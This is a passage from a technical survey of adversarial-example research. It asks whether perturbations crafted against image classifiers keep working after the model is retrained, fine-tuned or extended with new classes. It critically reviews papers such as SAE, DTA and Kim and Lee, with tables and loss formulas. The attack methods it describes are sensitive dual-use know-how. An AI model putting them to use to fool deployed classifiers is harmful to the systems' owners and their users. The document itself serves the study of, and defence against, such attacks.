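| Dog | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Bicycle (target) | 2.00 | 3.16 |
| Motorcycle (new) | 1.90 | 3.30 |

Once the owner adds the class "motorcycle", the model answers "motorcycle" instead of "bicycle". The targeted attack then fails, although the perturbation raises the score for "bicycle" as much as before. The attacker couldn't have used the old model to steer the perturbation away from "motorcycle", because that model had no such class. To last, a perturbation therefore needs features that distinguish the target from classes the owner might add later. Features that the target shares with many similar objects are a poor choice, even if every model recognises them.

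Forgetting can also put the target class out of reach of every perturbation within the budget. If training on new classes lowers the "bicycle" score by 3 on every picture, the margin in the first example grows from 1 to 4. Even a perturbation computed on the new model shifts the score by at most 1.93, so it can't reach the target. In a deep network, the target may no longer share a boundary with the picture's current class, and Fawzi and colleagues treat the distance to such a class as infinite.

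A researcher with access to the updated model can tell the two problems apart by computing a fresh perturbation. If the fresh one succeeds where the old one fails, the old one was out of date. If both fail, the target class may be out of reach, or the attack may be too weak. The model may have lost its ability to recognize the picture's correct class too. In that case, the clean picture may already get a wrong label, and the perturbation has to raise the target's score above that of a different class.

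### Accurate models share perturbations, but not necessarily the old one

Some theory seems to promise that perturbations will last. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, proved that two classifiers that rarely disagree must share adversarial perturbations. They assume that a generator produces all pictures from lists of normally distributed random numbers, and that it is smooth, so a small change to the list makes only a small change to the picture. Let s be the share of pictures on which the two classifiers disagree. If no class is too large, the share of pictures for which one perturbation changes both classifiers' answers is at least

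1 − √(π/2) · e^(−r²/2) − 2s

Here r is how far the attacker may move in the space of random numbers. The generator's smoothness limits how much that move changes the image. With r = 2 and 5% disagreement, the guarantee is 73%.

The proof relies on the fact that, in a normal distribution with many dimensions, most points lie close to any region that contains at least half of the probability. Pictures that neither classifier labels "dog" form such a region, so most dog pictures are close to a picture that both classifiers label as something else.

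The theorem shows only that a shared perturbation exists, and the attacker may have computed a different one on the old model. The theorem is also about untargeted attacks, so the classifiers may give different wrong answers.

The same property gives a much weaker guarantee for a target class. With ten equally common classes and 5% disagreement, both classifiers output the target for at least 5% of pictures, and at least 64% of all pictures lie within r = 2 of that shared region. With 1,000 equally common classes, each covers only 0.1% of pictures, so 5% disagreement could leave no shared region for the target. Even if the classifiers disagreed on only 0.05% of pictures, only about 10% of all pictures would be guaranteed to lie within r = 2 of the shared region.

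The perturbations in these guarantees may also be large. Under the corresponding bound for a single classifier on CIFAR-10, a quarter of pictures have adversarial perturbations no longer than 10% of the picture's length. For two ordinary networks, the actual length was about 0.02%. And real pictures may not come from a smooth generator. According to the paper, if human vision withstands small perturbations, a smooth generator with very many random inputs can't describe natural images.

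Chen and Liu, in *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks*, offer a different reason why perturbations might survive a change of model. They assume that natural pictures lie on a thin, curved surface in the space of all possible pictures, and that a classifier's score is the product of two factors, one that separates the classes and one that depends on the distance from the surface. The second factor becomes negative far enough from the surface, which reverses the classifier's answer. If two classifiers share the second factor, adversarial examples off the surface transfer from one to the other, even if the first classifier is inaccurate.

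On this account, a perturbation could survive an update without containing any features of the target class, as long as what the model has learned about normal data stays the same. Training on new classes might well change that. The detailed analysis covers only two classes, so it can't distinguish the target from other wrong answers. Chen and Liu proved that the examples transfer between their idealised classifiers, but for neural networks that closely approximate those classifiers, they could prove only that the second network becomes less confident.

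### Where two target regions overlap

A model's target region is the set of all pictures it labels as the target class. An attacker looks for a picture that is close to the original and inside the old model's target region. The perturbation survives an update if that picture is also inside the new model's target region, but an attack on a single model does not favour pictures that are in both regions.

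*Concept-based Adversarial Attack* uses this idea to explain why strong target-class features help an attack transfer, since they place the altered picture in the overlap. The paper illustrates the regions without measuring them, but one of its experiments fits the explanation. For each of 780 subject-target pairs, the researchers generated ten candidate pictures and kept one in which the target got its best rank on ResNet-50. When several candidates tied, one rule chose the candidate with the lowest target probability and another chose the one with the highest.

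ResNet-50, the old model, ranked the target first for 97.8% of pictures under both rules, but DenseNet-161 had the target among its top five for 3.9% of pictures under the first rule and 11.5% under the second. Pictures deeper inside the old model's region for the target are more likely to remain inside a new model's, although DenseNet-161 still ranked the target first for only 2.8% of them.

Leaving the correct class is easier than reaching a target class. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that the distance from a picture to a model's boundary is on average larger than the gap between two models' boundaries in the same direction. A perturbation that goes well past the old model's boundary is therefore likely to cross the new model's boundary too.

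A perturbation can also cross a deep network's decision boundary in more than one direction. In a two-class linear model, moving at right angles to w never changes the answer, but the same paper found a 25-dimensional space of adversarial examples that transferred between two networks trained on handwritten digits. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) searched for the nearest boundary along successive independent directions and found that the distance increased smoothly from one direction to the next. A perturbation that combines several such directions might survive an update that blocks one of them, so low agreement with the single shortest direction doesn't necessarily mean the perturbation will fail.

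## Do adversarial examples survive retraining, fine-tuning and continued training?

Most experiments on updated models use untargeted attacks, so they can show that an old perturbation still causes errors, but not that it still produces the answer the attacker chose. How often it still causes errors depends largely on how much the new model retains from the old one.

### Retraining the same design

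*Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) reports an early test. Object detectors draw a box around each object in a picture and label it. The attack gives each candidate box a random wrong label, then repeatedly adjusts the picture to lower the scores of the correct labels and raise those of the wrong ones. The researchers measured the damage in mean average precision (mAP), which is high when a detector locates and labels objects correctly.

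The model attacked in the table is a detector based on the ZFNet network and trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of labelled photographs.

| Source of the perturbation | Victim's mAP |
|---|---|
| No perturbation | 58.70% |
| The victim itself | 3.61% |
| Same design, trained on the 2007 and 2012 editions | 13.14% |
| Same design, trained only on 2012 photographs | 30.41% |
| Different design (VGG-16), trained on the 2007 edition | 56.41% |
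| The victim itself, with rows or columns of the perturbation shuffled | 58.33% |

Perturbations from the detector trained on both editions caused 83% of the drop that a direct attack caused, but that detector's training data included all of the victim's training pictures. When the two detectors shared no training pictures, the figure was 51%. Changing the design reduced the effect far more than changing the data did, with the VGG-16 detector's perturbations causing only 4% of the direct drop. Shuffling kept each perturbation's size but removed nearly all of its effect, so the damage came from the pattern.

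Detectors of this kind normally start from a network already trained on ImageNet, so both versions probably shared a pretrained network as well as a design. Nakkiran's experiments with small images are closer to retraining from scratch. More than half of the ordinary PGD perturbations in those experiments still produced the target label on a newly trained classifier. Counting any wrong label as a success would give at least as high a share, so many perturbations survive a single retraining.

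### Fine-tuned models and their relatives

Organisations usually download a large network pre-trained on a broad dataset and fine-tune it for their own task, rather than train one from scratch. An attacker can download the same pre-trained network and compute perturbations on it without seeing the fine-tuned version.

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, tested how much this shared ancestry helps an attacker. In one experiment, the surrogate was a five-layer network that had learned handwritten digits from the 60,000 pictures in MNIST. The victims had to recognise digits from another collection, USPS, with only 74 training pictures. The researchers compared three ways of training the victim:

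- fine-tuning it from the surrogate's weights
- starting both the victim and the surrogate from a third network, trained on photographs of house numbers, and fine-tuning each separately
- training it from random weights

The attack used FGSM with a budget equivalent to about 16/255, only on pictures that the victim classified correctly when clean. The fine-tuned victim's accuracy fell to 17.53%, while the victim that shared a common ancestor with the surrogate kept 70.59% and the one trained from random weights kept more than 80%. The last victim differed in training data as well as starting weights, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of a new random start. The large gap between the first two victims shows that a surrogate is much more useful to an attacker when it is the victim's direct parent than when it is a sibling.

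A common ancestor doesn't always help attacks transfer. In another task, the surrogate and victim both started from a network trained on handwritten digits, then learned to recognise digits on coloured backgrounds. Transfer between them, relative to a direct attack, was weaker than between two networks trained independently. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the ancestor's data were too different from both later tasks. They also found that attacks transferred better to a fine-tuned model when the old and new tasks looked more alike.

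On the USPS task, perturbations from the parent did more damage than FGSM perturbations computed on the fine-tuned victim itself. This result reflects the limits of FGSM as much as it reflects inheritance. Fine-tuning made the victims more resistant to direct FGSM attacks, and FGSM is a weak direct attack because it takes only one gradient step. An iterated attack on the victim might well have done more damage than the parent's perturbations.

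### Attacking the layers that change least

In *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, Ban and Dong (2022) compared weights before and after fine-tuning and found that the early layers changed least. Those layers respond to edges and textures, which are useful for almost any set of pictures. Later layers respond to more specialised features, so a new task changes them more.

Their attack therefore looks for a universal perturbation that makes the first layer's outputs as large as possible. If f₁ stands for those outputs, it maximises the average of

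‖f₁(x + δ)‖²

over many pictures, within a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255. The stronger versions also cover the second layer, and the strongest uses random noise with different averages and spreads, to prepare the perturbation for datasets whose brightness and contrast differ from ImageNet's.

Ban and Dong tested the perturbations on models fine-tuned for ten tasks, such as recognising cars, pets and food. The average error rate was 72.20% for models fine-tuned from a ResNet-101, 77.80% for those from a ResNet-50 and 95.30% for those from a ViT, compared with 43.86%, 55.16% and 55.16% for standard universal perturbations. The error rate varied widely between tasks. For the ResNet-101, it was 94.24% on cars but only 11.40% on house numbers.

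They also varied which layer the attack disturbs. Attacking the middle layers worked best on ImageNet, the pre-training dataset, but attacking the earliest layers worked best on the fine-tuned models. An attacker who chose layers by their success on the original model would therefore have chosen the wrong ones for a perturbation meant to survive fine-tuning.

This attack has no target class. Its perturbations survive fine-tuning because they cause large activations in early layers that the fine-tuned models keep. A perturbation can therefore survive fine-tuning without features of a target class.

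But early layers are not always the best choice. In *Downstream Transfer Attack*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested Ban and Dong's method on vision transformers with three kinds of pre-training. After full fine-tuning, the average error rate was 94.74% for MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures. It was 34.39% for AugReg, which learns from labels, and 23.02% for DINO, which learns to match different views of the same picture. Ban and Dong's figure of 95.30% came from an MAE network, so it doesn't apply to vision transformers in general.

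DTA, an attack by Zheng and colleagues, chooses which layers to disturb for each picture. A transformer represents small patches of the picture as separate lists of numbers, and DTA changes the picture so that these lists point in directions as different as possible from the clean picture's. It tries the first layer, and if the cosine similarity there stays above 0.25, it searches the middle and late layers for the four it can disturb most. The chosen layers were usually early ones for MAE, middle ones for DINO and the last ones for AugReg. So an attacker has to consider both how easily a small perturbation can disturb a layer and how little fine-tuning changes it.

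### How much fine-tuning it takes

Owners can fine-tune every weight or only a few. LoRA leaves the original weights fixed and learns small corrections to some of them, while AdaptFormer adds small trainable modules alongside the existing layers. Zheng and colleagues tried three attacks on models fine-tuned in each way, with a budget of 10/255 for DTA. NRDM, an earlier attack, pushes a layer's features as far as possible from those of the clean picture. The table shows averages over ten datasets and the three kinds of pre-training.

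| Attack | All weights fine-tuned | LoRA | AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban and Dong's method | 50.72% | 63.22% | 66.50% |
| NRDM | 82.49% | 85.81% | 92.53% |
| DTA | 93.11% | 95.22% | 95.32% |

All three attacks did better when the original weights stayed fixed, as inheritance would lead us to expect. The difference is small for DTA, partly because it had little room to improve. On several ten-class datasets, its error rate was already close to 90%, the rate for random guessing. These error rates cover the whole test set, so they include pictures that the victim would have mislabelled without the attack.

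The effect is clearer for a DINO network fine-tuned to recognise house numbers. NRDM produced an error rate of 13.66% when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights, 62.64% when they used LoRA, and 85.16% when they used AdaptFormer. House numbers look little like the ImageNet photographs used for pre-training, so full fine-tuning may have had to change the network more than usual.

*SW-ProxyCE* (Cong, Liu and Wu, 2026) finds a similar pattern outside image recognition, in electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. The attack targets private models built on public EEG encoders. The attacker calculates the average embedding of each class from a few labelled recordings of that class (20 in the main experiments). A single FGSM step then makes a recording look less like its own class and more like the others. Across three general-purpose encoders,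 accuracy averaged over the classes fell by 31.78 percentage points when the owner had trained only a new output layer, and by 14.02 points when the owner had fine-tuned the whole model.

The exception was MIRepNet, an encoder pre-trained specifically to recognise imagined movements, the same task the victim models performed. Models built by adding only a new output layer to it lost 44.06 and 47.52 points in two test set-ups, and fully fine-tuned versions lost more, 48.61 and 59.92 points. Fine-tuning all the weights may leave the features that the attack uses largely in place if the model has already learned most of what the task requires during pre-training.

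Knowledge of the victim's classes also made perturbations much more durable in this experiment, even though the attack was untargeted. Across the general-purpose encoders, the attack that used class averages reduced accuracy by 22.90 points on average, compared with 5.93 for an attack that only pushed the embedding away from its original position. Ban and Dong's results show that class information isn't necessary, however.

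*Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) computes a perturbation on a public encoder and reports that it remained effective after users had fine-tuned the encoder on STL10, a set of photographs in ten classes. The proposed reason is that the encoder had nearly finished learning, so its weights hardly changed. In *TRAP* (2026), the attacker places a visible patch in a robot's camera view to try to hijack the reasoning of the model that controls the robot. A patch computed on a fine-tuned version of MolmoAct succeeded 48.05% of the time on that version and 18.39% on its pre-trained parent. Attacks usually transfer from the parent to the fine-tuned model rather than the reverse, but the result shows that fine-tuning can make two closely related models differ enough to remove most of an attack's success.

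All of these experiments compare different kinds of fine-tuning, or a model before and after fine-tuning. They don't show how an old perturbation loses its effect as a single training run continues.

### When the descendants do different jobs

A public encoder can be part of systems that do much more than classify pictures. In *As Firm As Their Foundations*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024) computed perturbations on CLIP's image encoders with a budget of 8/255 and tried them on more than 20 systems built with CLIP. Like DTA, their attack turns the features of each image patch away from those of the clean picture, but in all layers at once.

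The table shows results for perturbations computed on one version of CLIP, ViT-B/16. Higher scores are better for the victim on every measure.

| System | Task | Clean score | Perturbed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAN, with the same encoder design | labelling every pixel | 54.07 | 6.13 |
| Detic, with the same encoder design | detecting objects of familiar classes | 51.10 | 20.12 |
| LLaVA, with a larger CLIP encoder | describing pictures | 106.9 | 57.0 |
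| LLaVA, with a larger CLIP encoder | answering questions about pictures | 54.1 | 37.6 |

LLaVA kept the most performance on question answering, perhaps because such models can often guess an answer from the wording of the question. Detectors lost more on classes they had not trained on than on familiar ones. Under the best attack, they kept on average 29% of their clean performance on familiar classes and 14% on new ones. Hu and colleagues expected this, because detectors rely more on what CLIP learned when they have no training examples of a class.

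Shared pre-training seems to matter more here than shared architecture. Perturbations transferred much less well when they were computed on encoders that had CLIP's architecture but were trained to classify images. Some of the systems in this experiment keep their CLIP encoder's weights fixed, as the original LLaVA did, so their results show more about how an attack spreads through a shared component than about how it survives fine-tuning.

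Hu and colleagues noticed that different systems often made related mistakes. In their main example, most systems reported a person in a scene that contained none, although they were doing different tasks. The attack had not targeted "person" or any other class. LLaVA's description of the perturbed picture seemed to combine its descriptions of the clean picture and of the perturbation alone.

Among untargeted experiments, this result comes closest to showing that a perturbation has the same wrong meaning for models descended from one original. The researchers gave examples of the pattern but did not count how often the models' mistakes agreed. The pattern also fits the earlier finding that when an untargeted perturbation transfers between two models, they usually give the same wrong label.

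### Continued training with new classes

Class-incremental learning changes the same classifier repeatedly, whereas fine-tuning usually happens once. *Exploring Cross-Stage Adversarial Transferability in Class-Incremental Continual Learning* (Kim and Lee, 2025) tests whether untargeted perturbations computed at an early stage still fool the final model.

They used two datasets. Split-MNIST introduces the ten digits in five stages of two, and Split-CIFAR100 introduces 100 classes in ten stages of ten. The digit classifier was a simple fully connected network, and the CIFAR classifier was based on ResNet. Four training methods limited forgetting, all with the help of stored examples from earlier stages:

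- iCaRL mixes stored examples into training and compares pictures with the average features of each class.
- GDumb keeps a balanced set of stored examples and, in its standard form, trains a new network on them from scratch.
- ER-ACE and ER-AML replay stored examples with losses meant to stop new classes from abruptly disturbing the representations of old ones.

The attacks were FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, which combines four strong attacks and keeps the first perturbation that succeeds. The budget was 0.3 for the digits, or about 77/255, and 8/255 for CIFAR. For perturbations computed at stage a, the success rate on the final model f is

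(number of pictures with f(x) = y and f(x + δ) ≠ y) / (number of pictures with f(x) = y)

Both counts use test pictures from the classes introduced up to stage a. The formula leaves out pictures that the final model mislabels even without a perturbation, so forgetting alone can't count as a success.

The test pictures also change with the stage. Perturbations from the first CIFAR stage are tested on pictures from ten classes, and those from the last stage on pictures from all 100. A difference between two stages may therefore come from the age of the perturbation or from how well the final model has retained the older classes.

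The next table gives the results on Split-CIFAR100 for four of the ten stages. The last column shows a direct attack, because the surrogate and the victim are both the final model.

| Training method | Attack | From stage 1 | From stage 5 | From stage 9 | From stage 10 (direct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | FGSM | 69.7% | 77.3% | 82.2% | 83.6% |
| iCaRL | PGD | 70.2% | 79.6% | 85.7% | 89.1% |
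| iCaRL | AutoAttack | 64.8% | 64.6% | 66.3% | 92.8% |
| GDumb | FGSM | 70.1% | 70.8% | 97.2% | 80.2% |
| GDumb | PGD | 70.6% | 71.7% | 98.0% | 94.4% |
| GDumb | AutoAttack | 11.0% | 53.3% | 72.7% | 96.8% |
| ER-ACE | FGSM | 83.6% | 80.6% | 79.3% | 79.5% |
| ER-ACE | PGD | 84.0% | 80.3% | 79.6% | 82.1% |
| ER-ACE | AutoAttack | 44.3% | 36.3% | 48.7% | 86.2% |
| ER-AML | FGSM | 73.2% | 72.0% | 73.1% | 74.5% |
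| ER-AML | PGD | 73.6% | 71.9% | 73.7% | 78.3% |
| ER-AML | AutoAttack | 27.3% | 32.7% | 37.5% | 83.5% |

After nine further rounds of training, FGSM and PGD perturbations from the first stage still fooled the final model on 70% to 84% of pictures. Kim and Lee describe the drop with FGSM, from 83.6% to 69.7%, as small. They attribute these two figures to GDumb in their text, but their table lists them under iCaRL.

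They also conclude that perturbations from later stages transfer better. That holds for iCaRL with FGSM and PGD, where success rises fairly steadily. It doesn't hold for ER-ACE, whose oldest perturbations did slightly better than those from stage 9, and the trend is barely visible for ER-AML.

The results on Split-MNIST look quite different. FGSM is left out of the table because its rates were within one percentage point of PGD's.

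| Training method | Attack | From stage 1 | From stage 3 | From stage 4 | From stage 5 (direct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | PGD | 77.4% | 92.7% | 94.1% | 95.3% |
| iCaRL | AutoAttack | 77.4% | 87.8% | 75.1% | 95.3% |
| GDumb | PGD | 7.2% | 11.4% | 11.0% | 12.7% |
| GDumb | AutoAttack | 0.5% | 2.7% | 4.8% | 15.0% |
| ER-ACE | PGD | 7.8% | 11.2% | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| ER-ACE | AutoAttack | 0.4% | 5.4% | 6.5% | 18.8% |
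| ER-AML | PGD | 2.0% | 8.7% | 12.5% | 14.8% |
| ER-AML | AutoAttack | 0.6% | 3.8% | 7.0% | 17.6% |

For three of the four methods, even direct attacks succeeded on fewer than 19% of pictures. That is surprisingly low for undefended networks attacked with such a large budget, and it means the success rate of older perturbations had little room to fall.

The high rates for iCaRL also need careful interpretation. FGSM and PGD compute perturbations differently, yet their rates were identical to three decimal places at every stage. If the final model classified nearly all clean digits correctly, the rates also imply that it classified only about 420 to 480 perturbed pictures correctly at each stage, even as the number tested grew from about 2,000 to 10,000. Both patterns would appear if the final model gave the same answer to almost every heavily perturbed digit. In that case, the experiment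 would provide little evidence about whether a particular perturbation lasts.

### Was it the pattern or just the noise?

A test with random noise of the same strength would help to settle this, but Kim and Lee report none. The missing test also matters for Split-CIFAR100, where GDumb's final model has to learn 100 classes from a limited set of stored examples. Many of its correct answers may therefore have small margins, and random noise alone might make some of them wrong.

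Random noise often has very little effect, as with most of the EEG models that Cong and colleagues tested. But in one of their emotion-recognition experiments, noise reduced accuracy from 78.25% to 60.96%, while the attack reduced it to 29.47%. Without the noise control, they would have attributed the whole 49-point drop to the attack, when noise alone could account for 17 points. Shuffling the perturbation, as Xie and colleagues did, is another easy way to make the same check.

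### Why AutoAttack's perturbations fade faster

AutoAttack was the strongest direct attack on Split-CIFAR100 for every training method, but its perturbations from earlier stages always succeeded less often than PGD's. The contrast was greatest for GDumb, where AutoAttack's success rate was 96.8% for a direct attack and 11.0% for perturbations from the first stage.

The likely reason is that AutoAttack stops once it has fooled the old model, and one of its four attacks searches for the smallest change that works. Many of its examples may therefore lie just beyond the old boundary, where a small shift in the boundary can undo them. FGSM moves every pixel value by the full budget, even when a smaller change would be enough. In the linear account of decay, a perturbation that goes further past the margin can survive more reversed weights.

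The standard AutoAttack program may also have contributed, because it leaves a picture unchanged if the model under attack already mislabels it. If Kim and Lee ran it this way, some of the "perturbed" pictures from earlier stages were clean, and the final model would have labelled them correctly. Direct attacks don't have this problem, because the formula counts only pictures that the final model labels correctly when clean.

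An adversarial example's high success rate on the old model poorly predicts whether it will still work on the updated one. A defender who tested only old examples made with AutoAttack would also underestimate how much damage examples from simpler attacks can still do.

### Similar weights and steeper losses

Kim and Lee propose two reasons why old perturbations keep working. The first is that successive models remain similar. They measured this with the cosine similarity between the models' weights and with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which tests whether two networks treat the same pairs of pictures as alike. On Split-MNIST, both measures rose as the surrogate's stage came closer to the final one, and so did the ratio of transferred success to direct success.

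This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because each training method has only a few stages to compare. Anything else that changes steadily from stage to stage, including the set of test pictures, would also correlate with success.

Similarity can't fully explain transfer, because similarity is the same in both directions and transfer is not. The table shows PGD success between the last two stages of Split-MNIST.

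| Direction | iCaRL | GDumb | ER-ACE | ER-AML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 4 to stage 5 | 94.1% | 10.9% | 11.8% | 12.7% |
| Stage 5 to stage 4 | 84.3% | 4.7% | 10.8% | 9.4% |

Perturbations worked better on the newer model for all four methods, although the difference for ER-ACE was only one percentage point. Kim and Lee's second reason is that each new stage makes the model easier to fool. They estimated a local Lipschitz constant, which here is the average length of the loss gradient:

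L = average of ‖∇ₓJ(x, y)‖₂ over the test pictures

When this average is large, a small change to the picture can change the loss a lot. The average rose from stage to stage on Split-MNIST, as did a measure of how sharply the loss curves when the last layer's weights change. Kim and Lee conclude that adding classes makes the model's boundaries finer and steeper.

This fits the estimate by Demontis and colleagues that a transferred perturbation's effect depends on how closely the two models' gradients align and how long the victim's gradient is. An update could reduce the alignment but lengthen the gradient enough to compensate. Adding classes also increases the number of wrong classes that count as success for an untargeted attack, while a targeted attack must make its target class outscore more alternatives. Kim and Lee's experiments don't separate the effect of added classes from that of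 a longer gradient.

### Defences designed for continued training

Adversarial training can make a classifier more robust, but a model that learns in stages may forget its robustness along with its old classes. Kim and Lee used Split-CIFAR100 to test three defences designed to prevent this. TABA stores examples near the class boundaries and blends examples from different stages during training. FLAIR trains on perturbed pictures while keeping the new model's outputs, and the flatness of its loss, close to those of the previous model. FLAIR+ adds random changes to the training pictures.

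All three defences, which trained on perturbed pictures at every stage, made old perturbations somewhat less successful. But FGSM perturbations from stage 9, one stage before the final model, still fooled that model on nearly half of the pictures in some cases, compared with 73% to 97% for the four undefended training methods.

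## Do perturbations aimed at a target class last when a classifier learns new classes?

To last, a targeted perturbation must keep producing the same wrong answer after every update, even as the classifier learns new classes. In *Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning* (AAAI 2026), Liu and colleagues measured how often perturbations from six existing attacks do this. They also proposed SAE ("sustainable adversarial example"), an attack designed to last longer.

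### One perturbation, ten models

Liu and colleagues split both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, into ten groups of ten classes. They trained a ResNet-32 on the CIFAR-100 groups and a ResNet-50 on the ImageNet-100 groups, one group at a time. SAE computes a single universal perturbation at the first stage, when the model has learned only ten classes. The attacker adds it to test pictures and submits them to all ten versions of the model, one from each stage. The target is always one of the first ten classes, so by the last stage the model has been trained on nine more groups since learning it.

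The attacker has the first model's weights, CLIP and a public set of pictures from other classes. The attacker also knows the names of all 100 classes, including the 90 that the owner hasn't added yet, but doesn't have the owner's training pictures or know how the owner updates the model. There were nine update methods:

- Finetune simply continues training on the new classes.
- Replay mixes stored pictures of old classes into the training data.
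- MEMO, DER and Foster extend or adjust the network as classes arrive.
- BiC and WA correct the model's bias towards the newest classes.
- iCaRL and PodNet use distillation, which penalises the new model for departing from the old one.

The six earlier attacks were MI-FGSM, CleanSheet, UnivIntruder and the generators AIM, CGNC and GAKer. The paper gives a perturbation budget of 32/255 but doesn't say whether every earlier attack used it.

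The main results are sustained success rates averaged over ten target classes, so an attack can score 10% even if it survives no updates. Unperturbed pictures would also score at most about 10%, because the model gives each picture one label, which can match only one of the ten targets.

### Another wrong answer, or harmless noise?

Liu and colleagues attribute the failures to drift, which they say makes most perturbations either push the model to a wrong class other than the target or become harmless noise.

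Their results don't show how often each of these happens, because the tables report only targeted success. The researchers left out untargeted attacks because, they say, a strong enough perturbation can mislead these models anyway. That suggests they expected the model to still give a wrong answer in many of the cases where an attack missed its target class.

Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of a picture that contribute most to a class's score, provides some visual evidence. For the earlier attacks, the regions that contributed to the target class shrank as the model learned more classes. They would shrink whether the model returned to the correct answer or switched to a different wrong one. Telling these outcomes apart would require recording the model's answer to every picture at every stage, with and without the perturbation, and with random noise of the same strength for comparison.

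### How SAE builds its perturbation

SAE takes its description of the target class from CLIP, which stays the same however often the owner updates the classifier. As in UnivIntruder, the attack compares the direction in which the perturbation moves a picture's embedding with the direction from the picture's own name to the name of the target. But where UnivIntruder has a separate direction for each of the other classes, SAE averages their text embeddings and uses one direction for all of them. If s₊ is the cosine similarity with the target's direction and s₋ is the similarity with the averaged one, the loss is

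−log [ s₊ / (s₊ + s₋) ]

With s₊ = 0.3 and s₋ = 0.2, the loss is 0.51. If s₊ rises to 0.4 and s₋ falls to 0.1, the loss drops to 0.22. The formula as printed works only when both similarities are positive. At s₊ = −0.1 and s₋ = 0.3, for example, the logarithm is undefined. UnivIntruder avoids this problem by taking exponentials first.

The second part of the loss comes from the first version of the classifier:

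−log pₜ − Σ log(1 − pⱼ)

Here pₜ is that model's probability for the target, and the sum runs over the other classes. Liu and colleagues expect this model's gradients to remain useful because update methods that protect old knowledge also preserve much of the old gradients. They did not measure how similar successive models' gradients were.

SAE also removes public pictures that already resemble the target class. If the target is "road", a picture labelled "bicycle" may already contain a road, and the effect of that road would be wrongly attributed to the perturbation. SAE averages the first model's embeddings of several example pictures of the target, then drops any public picture whose similarity to that average, rescaled to between 0 and 1, is above 0.7. It then applies random transformations to the remaining pictures, much as UnivIntruder does.

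Only the CLIP part of the loss can use the names of future classes, since the first model has outputs for just ten classes. In principle this is a big advantage, because the attacker can steer a "bicycle" perturbation away from "motorcycle" before the owner adds that class. But in SAE's formula, each of the 99 other names makes up only about 1% of the average, so the attack steers away from other classes in general more than from "motorcycle" in particular. It might work nearly as well if the attacker knew only the first ten names. Liu and colleagues did not test this, although an outsider would rarely know every class an owner is going to add.

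### How large is the improvement?

According to the abstract, SAE beats the earlier attacks by an average of 31.28 percentage points. That figure compares SAE with the mean of all six earlier attacks. The mean is low because CleanSheet, GAKer and CGNC scored below 4% on both datasets, and AIM and UnivIntruder scored below 4% on ImageNet-100.

The sustained rates also include the first model, whose weights the attacker had. If S is the sustained rate over ten stages, the average over the nine later stages is between (10S − 100)/9 and 10S/9, because the first stage's rate can be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The ranges below come from this formula.

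| Attack | CIFAR-100, all stages | CIFAR-100, stages 2 to 10 | ImageNet-100, all stages | ImageNet-100, stages 2 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 50.07% | 44.5–55.6% | 29.71% | 21.9–33.0% |
| UnivIntruder | 32.49% | 25.0–36.1% | 2.11% | 0–2.3% |
| MI-FGSM | 21.64% | 12.9–24.0% | 20.84% | 12.0–23.2% |
| AIM | 19.32% | 10.4–21.5% | 2.33% | 0–2.6% |
| CleanSheet | 3.46% | 0–3.8% | 0.05% | 0–0.1% |
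| GAKer | 0.62% | 0–0.7% | 0.23% | 0–0.3% |
| CGNC | 0.17% | 0–0.2% | 0.06% | 0–0.1% |

SAE's lead over the best earlier attack is 17.6 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.9 on ImageNet-100. On CIFAR-100 the lead holds regardless of the first-stage results, because the bottom of SAE's range is above the top of UnivIntruder's. On ImageNet-100 the ranges for SAE and MI-FGSM overlap slightly. However, MI-FGSM had the first-stage model's gradients, so it probably succeeded on nearly every picture at that stage. If so, its later average was about 12%, and SAE's was clearly higher.

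Liu and colleagues also report that SAE's success rate averaged 35.45% when the first stage is excluded. This figure must cover both datasets, so the comparable average with the first stage included is 39.89%, the mean of 50.07% and 29.71%. The two averages imply that SAE succeeded on about 80% of pictures at the first stage, so its average over the later stages was a little under half its initial rate.

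### Some attacks failed before the first update

Without the first stage, SAE leads by 28.76 points, which implies that the six earlier attacks averaged only 6.7% over the later stages and about 26% on the first model. Much of their poor performance is therefore unrelated to updates.

The clearest case is CleanSheet on ImageNet-100, which averaged 0.00% with eight of the nine update methods. That average includes the first stage, so the perturbation can't have worked there either. UnivIntruder can't have exceeded about 21% on the first ImageNet-100 model, although its reported score on ResNets trained on all of ImageNet was 77.6%. One possible reason is that a network trained on ten classes needs only features that separate those ten, so it may never learn many of the features that a 1,000-class network, or CLIP, associates with "candy store".

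The choice of surrogate could also explain some of these failures, because a generator trained on an unrelated network would start at a disadvantage compared with an attack that has the first model's weights. Liu and colleagues say that MI-FGSM relies on the first model's gradients, and UnivIntruder uses CLIP by design. They fault CleanSheet for ignoring the classifier under attack, which suggests that its surrogates were other networks. The paper names no surrogate for AIM, CGNC or GAKer. *SAE*, the guide by Liu, Liu and colleagues to their code, lists the attacks but not the surrogates.

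AIM's results on CIFAR-100 are especially odd. Its sustained rate was 56.20% with WA and 48.47% with Foster, but no more than 0.05% with MEMO, DER, BiC and PodNet. The first stage has no old classes to protect, so WA and BiC should produce very similar first models, yet AIM's rate on BiC's first model can't have exceeded 0.4%. This gap is more likely to come from how the attack was run than from drift. Where AIM did work, SAE was ahead by only 7.3 points with WA and 1.0 point with Foster. An older attack that uses target-class features may therefore last about as long as SAE if it works on the first model.

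### What each part of SAE adds

Liu and colleagues removed parts of SAE in turn on CIFAR-100 to see which ones matter. They grouped the CLIP loss and the first model's loss into one module, and the filter and random transformations into another.

| Version | Sustained success rate |
|---|---|
| Neither module | 21.64% |
| Filter and transformations only | 23.13% |
| CLIP and first-model losses only | 42.82% |
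| Both modules | 50.07% |

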